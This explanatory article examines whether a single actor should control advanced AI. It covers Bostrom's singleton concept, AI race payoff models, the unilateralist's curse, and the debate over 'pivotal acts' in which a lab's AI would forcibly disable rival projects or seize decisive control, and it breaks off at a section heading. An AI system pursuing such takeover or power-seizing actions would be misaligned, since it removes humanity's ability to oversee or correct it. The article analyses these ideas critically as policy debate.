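# Should one actor control advanced AI? The singleton and benevolent-hegemon arguments

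## What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level, strong enough that nobody can displace it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in the early 2000s, and it is now common in arguments over who should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that only a single global agency could stop AI developers from racing one another, hold states to their agreements and prevent a catastrophe. Opponents answer that a power nobody can displace would itself be among the worst dangers of advanced AI, no matter who held it or how good their intentions were.

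### Bostrom's definition

In set theory, a singleton is a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the word for a political order with a single agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Both powers are required, so an empire that taxed every continent but might fall to a revolt in its provinces would not be a singleton, and neither would a machine that could defeat any challenger but could not settle borders or collect taxes.

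Whether an actor is supreme depends on who is close enough to interfere. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within its reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Very different arrangements can count as singletons. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. He also allows for singletons without a ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could also produce a singleton. Suppose its followers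 must favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check who complies, outsiders gain by adopting it too, and eventually everybody does. If the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. A reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, loosely defines the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like one coherent agent.

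A singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide how it acts. Some singletons would have the faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement, but Bostrom warns against assuming that all would.

A singleton may govern much less than it could. Bostrom imagines a machine that people living under it would hardly notice from day to day, because it enforced only a few background conditions such as basic security. Participants in KatjaGrace's online reading group *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which worked through Bostrom's later book, discussed this case. One described a machine that let human development run its normal course and blocked only existential catastrophes. Another asked whether people would accept such a machine making war on a secret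 project to build a rival AI. The reply was that it would sabotage the project or contain the resulting AI, and would not need to attack anyone. That may be so, but even the most limited singleton, one that people hardly notice, must be able to shut down a challenger that resists.

All these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, situations in which everyone would do better if all held back but each has a reason not to. The benefits Bostrom claims for a good singleton come from this ability, and he concedes that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. The word is neutral, so an argument for having *some* singleton, say a democratic world republic, does very little to support a particular candidate such as a company's AI system, which would need a separate argument.

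### World governments, hegemons and monopolies

Three older ideas are easy to confuse with a singleton. The first is world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. In the early fourteenth century, for example, Dante proposed a universal monarch who would stand above all other rulers and judge their disputes. Bostrom treats world government as one type of singleton among many. Another of his examples, a self-enforcing moral code, would be a singleton with no government at all. A world parliament would not meet his definition if the larger states could safely ignore its laws, even if it were called a world government.

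A hegemon is a dominant actor that may still face serious challengers. After 1945 the United States had the world's strongest economy and, for about four years, the only atomic weapons, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes a post-war plan whose distribution of votes would have secured American dominance for a generation. The plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies on the United Nations Security Council, and the Cold War followed.

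Participants in KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have gone further and dominated the world. One suggested that it might have done so by attacking Soviet cities in the first year while continuing to produce bombs. Another doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, any small group inside it would have found that hard to do. The question can't be settled because the war did not happen, but the disagreement shows how uncertain the line between a hegemon and a potential singleton can be, even when the facts are known. A *benevolent* hegemon uses its dominance to provide order and safety for others as well as for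 itself, and it need not be strong enough to be a singleton.

A monopolist in the ordinary sense has less power than a singleton, because it controls a market but is still subject to a state. Standard Oil, for example, dominated American oil refining until the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the word much more broadly when it warns of a "strategic monopoly" on power, meaning one state's complete dominance, with the fate of its rivals subject to its will. It compares this to the Conquistadors' dominance over the Aztecs. It distinguishes a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could widely subdue its adversaries but nuclear deterrence would still hold. In Bostrom's vocabulary, a state with subnuclear dominance would be a hegemon, and one with a strategic monopoly would be a singleton or close to becoming one.

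### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

One of his reasons is historical. Human beings have lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have recently added regional alliances, multinational organisations and forms of international governance. If this trend towards larger units continues, it ends in a single one. The other reason is technological. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI might all make a singleton easier to create. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could also give one agency enough of a lead to stop the rest from catching up.

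Neither reason is conclusive. The historical trend has produced larger units, but all of them have had neighbours and rivals, and the newest are looser than nation states. The United Nations, for example, cannot tax anyone. Bostrom notes that technology can help or hinder a singleton, since wider use of cryptography may make singletons that rely on strong central control harder to form. He adds that a disaster could speed up a singleton's formation, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war. He also says that people might resist, and that enlightened resistance would make a singleton less likely if the drawbacks and risks of creating it outweighed the benefits.

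The hypothesis doesn't predict when a singleton will form, and a person can believe it while dreading the outcome. It matters more because a singleton could be permanent. Bostrom writes that with good enough surveillance and security technology, a singleton might be perpetually stable, because it could prevent any internal challenge from emerging. A state of affairs that nobody can undo any longer, good or bad, is usually called *lock-in*.

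### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Bostrom's note treats AI as one of several routes to a singleton. In the current debate, AI is the main route, and the argument relies on a few more terms.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly everything that matters for power, including science, strategy, persuasion, engineering and warfare.

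An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it as years of advances compressed into months or less. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them and, according to the paper, are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. It is less certain that an explosion would follow, but the paper presents preliminary evidence that it could.

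Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend or, more ambitiously, what is good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that definitions vary. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most research in practice aims only to make AI behave as intended. This matters for the question of who should control AI, because an AI that faithfully does what its developer wants is only as good for everyone else as what the developer wants.

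A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else if it chose to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that the holder could become a singleton by using this lead to stop all other AI programs by force, making its dominance permanent. In writing on AI safety, a *pivotal act* is a hypothetical one-off action of this kind, in which the first holder of very powerful AI stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage doesn't necessarily become a singleton, since it could decline to use its lead or could give the technology away.

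Many writers have more or less taken the whole sequence for granted. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that the classic literature on alignment almost always assumed that the first AGI would end up in complete control, so only aligning that one system mattered. It finds a similar assumption behind much of the talk of an "AI race" and behind investors' valuations of AI companies.

### Why AI companies enter the question

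Earlier debates about world order were about emperors, states and leagues of states. This one also involves companies, because whoever builds and instructs the first superintelligence might acquire the controlling role without anyone having chosen them for it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation, suggests that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. The candidates would then include the frontier labs, the companies building the most capable AI models, and in particular the executives, board members and staff with direct power over those models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that power had gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks AI companies among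 the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, below China's ruling party, democracies that are competitive in AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that the companies control data centres, train the leading models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, but mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Sam Altman, who heads the rival company OpenAI, writes in *Our principles* (2026) that either a small handful of companies will hold power through superintelligence or people will hold it in a decentralized way, and he much prefers the second. Both men have an interest in how the public sees their companies, but their statements show that the heads of two leading labs regard the possibility as real, even though they don't prove that a lab could get so far.

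### The positions

Here, "the controller" means whoever holds the single controlling role over advanced AI, or is proposed for it. Running the only AGI project would not by itself make an actor a singleton, because a government might still be able to regulate the project or close it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, discusses how AGI projects should be run and governed, which is a question at this lower level. He compares the main models: an American-led "Manhattan project", an international body like CERN (the European physics laboratory) or Intelsat (a satellite consortium founded by governments), and the one he prefers, in which one or more companies have shareholders all over the world and a government sets the rules. He is agnostic about whether there should be one company or several. He notes that competition would limit how much any single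 company could shape the effects of AGI. A reader who wants the leading developer and its government to have a large say in those effects therefore has a reason to prefer one company, or very few.

The proposed controllers of advanced AI are a safety-minded frontier lab, a single nation, a coalition of democracies, an international body and an AI system. Some of their advocates want a controller strong enough to be a singleton, and others would settle for a benevolent hegemon. Pluralists reject all five and argue that control should stay divided among actors who can check one another.

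## The case for a single controller: races, defection and catastrophe

People who want a single controller for advanced AI usually start from dangers that separate actors cannot manage among themselves. At full strength their argument has four premises:

1. Some technologies can destroy civilisation, and advanced AI may be one of them.
2. Independent actors who develop such a technology have reason to cut corners on safety, and to break any promise not to.
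3. Agreements between these actors fail unless someone enforces them.
4. Only an agency above all the actors can enforce an agreement on them.

According to this argument, a world of independent actors will sooner or later suffer a catastrophe unless a singleton forms first, because small risks add up. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year comes to a 63% chance over a century.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists four coordination problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies hold power at the top level. One is the arms race, which is costly even if no war follows. Another is a race to colonise space, in which competitors use up resources that everyone could have shared. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts this outcome without a singleton. Bostrom also fears evolutionary competition that rewards the wrong traits and ends in a dystopia, which a singleton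 could prevent by changing which traits succeed.

The remaining problem is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or one person might gain a decisive technological lead, perhaps through superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. Bostrom notes that whoever gains this lead might then become a singleton. As a remedy, he recommends creating a singleton beforehand that divides the benefits more fairly. That counts against letting the winner of an AI race take control.

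### Two labs and a temptation

A hypothetical example shows why independent actors might cut safety work. Suppose labs A and B are competing for a prize worth 100 to the winner. Each can be careful or cut its safety work to go faster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one cuts safety work, it has a 90% chance of winning. Each lab that cuts safety work also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would leave both with nothing. The table gives the expected payoffs, with A's first.

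| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 9, 81 |
| **A cuts safety** | 81, 9 | 40, 40 |

The 81, for example, is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe times a 90% chance of winning 100. A does better by cutting whether B is careful (81 against 50) or cuts too (40 against 9). B faces the same choice, so both cut and each gets 40, although each would have got 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to be careful doesn't change this, since a lab gains 31 by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it. When both cut, everyone outside the two labs also faces a 20% chance of catastrophe.

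If an enforcer fines any lab 40 for cutting safety, cutting is worth 41 against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one, so each lab does better by being careful. Neither pays the fine, and both end up with 50. Any fine above 31 would work if the enforcer catches every offender. If it catches only half, the fine must exceed 62. Even a purely selfish lab has a reason to support this enforcer, provided its rival must obey it too.

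Some events at AI labs fit this picture. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company replaced that policy in February 2026. One executive reasoned that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the strongest safeguards it had planned "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and it now lists separately what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for an international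 framework that could slow AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

This evidence needs some care, because companies benefit from blaming rivals for promises they have dropped. Anthropic also gave other reasons, including uncertainty about whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds and a political climate hostile to regulation. Within months of its first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had voluntarily adopted broadly similar ones. So labs do sometimes follow one another towards caution, at least when it doesn't require them to give up too much. And the petitioners asked for a shared way to slow AI development, which is much more limited than putting one actor in control.

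The dilemma also depends on the payoffs. In the table, the labs lose only their prize in a catastrophe. If each lab instead counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 310, about three times the prize, it would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, and neither would need an enforcer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses this possibility for two states that can either race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. When both fear losing control of the AI enough, each pauses out of self-interest. When neither fears it much, both race, and this case includes the prisoner's dilemma. In between, the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up, or each state may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the last case, good inspections might be enough, because neither state wants to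 race if the other pauses.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited but growing as more people take the danger seriously. In other formal models, the outcome also depends on the size of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites one in which high risk rules out endless racing, though hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Whether the premise about cutting corners holds therefore depends on how bad the competitors believe a catastrophe would be, and they may be wrong.

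### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the premise that technology can destroy civilisation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it has no way to un-invent a technology.

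His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, governments could have closed physics departments, but students would have guessed the reason and scientists abroad would have found the secret for themselves. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass. Only a tiny fraction of the world's billions of people would want to destroy a city, but that would still be many people.

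The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, particularly where national security is at stake. People and states also have very diverse motives, so that many act from self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

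He divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops people before they act, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
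| 2b | Very many actors each do slight damage, and it adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Regulation, and global governance to make every state adopt it |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people go ahead by mistake | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

Bostrom classifies an AI race as Type 2a. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks, which is roughly the choice in the payoff table. But an AI disaster could also be Type 0. If every developer wrongly believed that a system was safe, perfect coordination would not prevent the disaster, and a singleton that shared their belief would launch the system too.

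Bostrom considers gentler responses before he turns to governance. He argues that stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, but that holding back particular dangerous technologies can allow time to develop protective ones. Changing people's motives helps little against Type 1 vulnerabilities. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because with some technologies one is enough to cause a catastrophe.

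That leaves two general remedies. One is *preventive policing* so effective that a state could intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings in real time, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The other remedy is *global governance* able to settle the most serious disputes between states even when they have strong reasons to defect. Some vulnerabilities would require both, because a state might refuse to police its own citizens.

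He also doubts that the world could wait until a danger is obvious to build these institutions. Treaties can take decades to negotiate, while a newly published method of mass destruction might leave only hours or days to respond. He cites the Cold War, when both superpowers knew that nuclear war could annihilate them and disarmament could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited reductions. But Bostrom also credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine. Weakly enforced agreements have partly worked, and whether that is good enough depends on how many failures the world could survive.

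Bostrom treats all this as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against other considerations. He acknowledges that such powers carry serious dangers but deliberately says very little about them, so the paper cannot settle whether anyone should have those powers.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger of having many independent actors that arises even if they all want only the common good. Suppose any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each judges whether the step would do more good than harm, and each may misjudge. The step happens if even one of them favours it, so the most optimistic actor in effect decides for everyone. In 1859, for instance, many people could have introduced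 wild rabbits to Australia. One grazier, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and released them, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* actors independently has a chance *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5% and there are five actors, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95^5, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten actors, that chance rises to 40%.

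These figures assume that the actors make their mistakes independently. Real actors often share information and assumptions, as an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledges. If all the actors shared exactly the same judgement, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would stay at 5% however many there were. The middle row below shows the chance if half of each actor's 5% comes from a mistake they all share.

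| | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| Half of the risk shared | 5% | 14% | 25% |
| Identical judgement | 5% | 5% | 5% |

AI labs hire from the same pool of researchers, who read the same papers, so their mistakes probably overlap considerably. This overlap makes having many labs less dangerous than the top row suggests. It also makes consultation less useful, since colleagues with the same blind spot will approve the same error.

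The unilateralist's curse can also block good steps. If a treaty needs the consent of ten states, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a good treaty fails about 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as a possible example. An advocate of a single controller can therefore argue that independent actors are too likely to do something reckless, and that giving each of them a veto would make agreement too hard.

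But the arithmetic does not show that a single controller would judge well. One with a 40% chance of misjudging would be as dangerous as ten independent actors with a 5% chance each. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which the tallest actor decides for everyone. The rule would remove the unilateralist's curse, but they find it unattractive, partly because it offers no protection against the tallest actor's errors and biases. The same objection applies to a controller who gets the role by being first.

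They prefer remedies that don't require a single controller. The actors can pool their information, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, follow existing laws or take a vote. In their five-actor model, a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the right answer in advance. A real precedent dates from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

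Voluntary remedies don't stop an actor who refuses to follow them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations able to alter the climate. Four agree to abide by a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, replies that ordinary international negotiation already keeps the curse under control in many areas, because it makes states share information and usually ends with the powerful ones accepting a result. He thinks negotiation works least well for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

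Too much conformity is also harmful. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and whistleblowers have often done good by defying their peers, and that unilateral action may have helped humanity on balance in the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them.

### From "a singleton" to "this lab"

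Even if every danger above is real, the need for coordination doesn't give us much reason to think we need a ruler. *Covenants with and without a Sword*, by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, challenges the common assumption that people cannot make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. An earlier version of the paper notes that fishers, herders and farmers who share irrigation water have repeatedly made rules, watched one another and punished those who broke them. These groups could learn from a bad season and try again, but a world that had lost control of a superintelligence could not. So the examples disprove the claim that agreements always fail without an outside enforcer, but they don't show that self-policing would be reliable enough for AI.

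Where enforcement *is* necessary, it need not come from one ruler. The fine in the payoff table requires someone who can detect a lab cutting corners and collect the money. That could be a national regulator if both labs are in one country, or an inspectorate set up by treaty if they are not. The enforcer doesn't have to own the labs or build any AI. With enough power, the treaty's members could together form a singleton, as could the followers of a self-enforcing moral code. A person could therefore accept all four premises and still want power divided among many actors.

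Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports a power to prevent the worst catastrophes, but does not require one that can make states cooperate on everything else. He suggests that even a surveillance system could need permission from several independent parties before it operates. But he also writes that the hypothesis alone would be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. Because the hypothesis is about preventing devastation, we cannot use it to judge which of these arrangements would be fairer or safer in other ways.

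To conclude that a particular AI lab should be the controller, its supporters need at least five more premises:

5. The lab can get there. It must gain enough power to hold back every rival, including governments.
6. Nothing else can get there in time. If regulation or a treaty could do the job soon enough, the lab would not need the role.
7. The lab will judge well, above all about whether its own AI is safe.
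8. It will not abuse the role, and neither will whoever later runs it.
9. Its mistakes can be undone.

None of these premises follows from the danger of AI races. That danger makes it more urgent to find *some* way of coordinating, but it doesn't make one company's executives any wiser or more honest. The last premise could be relaxed for a controller whose judgement was almost perfect, but it is essential for an ordinary group of people because they will make mistakes.

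The five premises can also each be plausible but unlikely to all be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. The lab might still be the best of several bad options, since every alternative depends on its own chain of premises. But its supporters have to make that comparison, which takes more than proving that races are dangerous.

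The lab's attempt to gain control could also increase the risk of catastrophe that its control is meant to reduce. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force, when opponents have significant power, could be costly and dangerous. A lab that tries to win the race peacefully still faces the incentives in the payoff table. If it has to cut safety to stay ahead, it adds to the risk before it can reduce it.

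## A safety-minded AI lab as the controller

Supporters of a careful lab can accept that racing adds to the danger and still want the lab to win. They expect someone to build advanced AI whatever the lab does, and they would rather the winner be careful than careless.

Most of their premises come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. It began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent system would be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he argues that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems but must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody would survive a misaligned system strong enough to kill everyone.

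The leading developer would also have limited time to act. AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If the leaders all held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Some of the later developers may not care about safety. In 2022 he singled out Facebook's AI research group, accusing its leaders of openly disdaining the subject.

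On this argument, a careful lab can't protect the world just by building something weak and harmless, since a rival could build something dangerous six months later. It has to use its lead to stop that, so it needs to be a long way ahead. If its rivals are 18 months behind and stopping them would take six months, the lab has a year for safety work. If they are only nine months behind, it has three months, and if alignment takes longer than that, it must either use an unsafe system or let a rival overtake it.

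### One system or many

In the January 2026 essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge uses "AI monotheism" for a future in which one AGI ends up controlling everything. So much would then depend on who finishes first. If the winning team fails to align its AGI, it doesn't matter that the second-place team could have succeeded. Even property would exist only at the AGI's discretion, so the values its makers gave it would determine almost everything. A lab's best strategy would be to work on alignment while racing and to give up only as much safety as winning requires, but it can hardly judge how much that is without knowing how close its rivals are. Millidge thinks this is largely the stated strategy of the leading Western labs, and calls it "highly fraught with risk".

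In "AI polytheism", many AIs of roughly equal power compete and cooperate. A developer who reaches AGI a few months late loses some market share. If the first AGI is flawed, people can learn from it and improve the next, and the other AIs may be able to contain it, provided attack isn't much easier than defence. But competition could also favour AIs that devote no resources to human welfare, so that even well-aligned ones would drift from their purpose or be outcompeted.

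Millidge leans towards expecting many AIs. To win outright, the leader's AI must improve itself much faster than rivals can catch up. If the leader is six months ahead and every lab's AI doubles in capability each month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival. If doubling takes three months, it is only four times as capable. Millidge estimated that training a successor model takes three to six months, so a lab with a six-month lead would get one or two rounds of improvement. Weaker AIs could also form a coalition against the strongest, as people do in multiplayer strategy games. Millidge calls the evidence weak and circumstantial, and allows that an AI able to learn without retraining might improve much faster.

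The disagreement has odd consequences for strategy. Security measures that stop a misaligned AI from attacking would also stop an aligned one from disabling its misaligned rivals. Someone who expects any singleton to be bad has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because a closer race gives the winner less time to take control.

### Pivotal acts

The pivotal act is the step in which the lab uses its lead to end the danger. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One of its examples is copying the minds of human researchers into computers and running them fast enough to do centuries of unhurried alignment research. Curing cancer would not count, because the danger from AI would be the same afterwards.

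Yudkowsky uses the narrower sense, and his usual example is destroying the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be for the task. He also denies that any pivotal act could be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work. An AI able to stop every rival could also kill everyone if its makers had misjudged it, so the plan depends on solving the same problem that makes careless rivals dangerous.

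In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) gave a fuller version of the plan by working backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would first need a stable period to work out what it wants, because anyone who rushed to lock in their own idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Someone would have to end the acute risk from AGI to reach that period, and MIRI thought the most likely way was to build an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed for that job. This is the most attractive form of the argument, because the project would remove the danger and leave the bigger decisions to everyone else.

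MIRI thought such a project would need trustworthy leaders committed to the common good, strong security, secrecy about its research and a lead long enough for extensive safety work. Its developers would also have to understand in some detail how their system solved problems. MIRI was describing a project it hoped would exist, not endorsing an existing lab. It did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions, though it thought some could come to meet them. It also did not insist that the project be a company, since it thought AGI might come from anything between a small start-up and a large multinational collaboration.

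### Critch's reply and the answers to it

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, reported in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that he had met at least a dozen people who went further and seriously wanted an AGI lab to shut down all the others by force. He wrote that he was relieved that the leading labs, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to hold this view.

He argued that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. The lab has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, which gives other institutions a reason not to work with it. As it grows, its staff begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If it obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors also learn of the plan as people change jobs. They then fear for their property and even their physical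 safety, and take more risks to get ahead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 20% if a careful lab wins and 60% if a careless one does. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 60%. If it enters and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 40%. But if its plan frightens everyone into hurrying, and this adds 20 points to both figures, the risk is 60% again, the same as if the lab had stayed out.

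Critch agreed that if the world let other projects carry on, one of them would probably cause human extinction. He wanted humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he rejected the idea that an AGI lab should plan to do this itself. He argued that a lab will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and that it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

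Several readers answered that the people who favour pivotal acts are the ones who expect no such help. One asked what use it was to say the job belonged to the United Nations if nobody could persuade it to care. Another suggested that technical and political ability can partly substitute for each other, so a lab with little political support needs a more powerful AI. Critch welcomed this suggestion. A third doubted the premise that Critch shared with his opponents, since a safe AGI might protect people through deterrence and better defences while other projects continued.

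In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch suggested an alternative in which many institutions could reach the same result step by step, without any one of them performing a pivotal act. He thought this would make relations between labs and militaries safer, but conceded that it would require a lot of coordination. One of his examples was a far more secure internet with a distributed system for disabling rogue AI.

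In the discussion under Critch's post, Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued that a lab that rules out pivotal acts is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself but may leave humanity more likely to suffer one. He expected careful projects to be slower than their rivals already, so any unnecessary step could be fatal. He also objected to making the subject taboo, because a pivotal act might prove necessary and people would then have to improvise one.

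Yudkowsky's questions are good, but a lab planning a pivotal act has to answer them too. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He argued that a lab strong enough to restrict everyone's access to powerful computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond.

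Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but expected them to learn a lot from experiments beforehand. He also thought aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, by speeding up alignment research and providing convincing evidence of what unaligned AI might do. He admitted that an international restriction on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but thought its chances were much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances of survival. This is a serious difficulty for the pivotal-act argument, because someone who gives the lab a tiny chance of success can't dismiss a treaty merely because it is unlikely to succeed.

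The first-try premise is still disputed. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) argues that developers only need to carry alignment over from each model to the next. It also argues that the sudden jump in capability Yudkowsky expected had not yet come, even though AI was already doing much of the work in AI research. One commenter replied that humans were still the bottleneck in that research, so nobody should have expected the jump yet. The commenter also thought people might need months or years to understand an AI's design for a pivotal act. Any time the lab spends checking such a design shortens its lead.

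### MIRI's turn to an international halt

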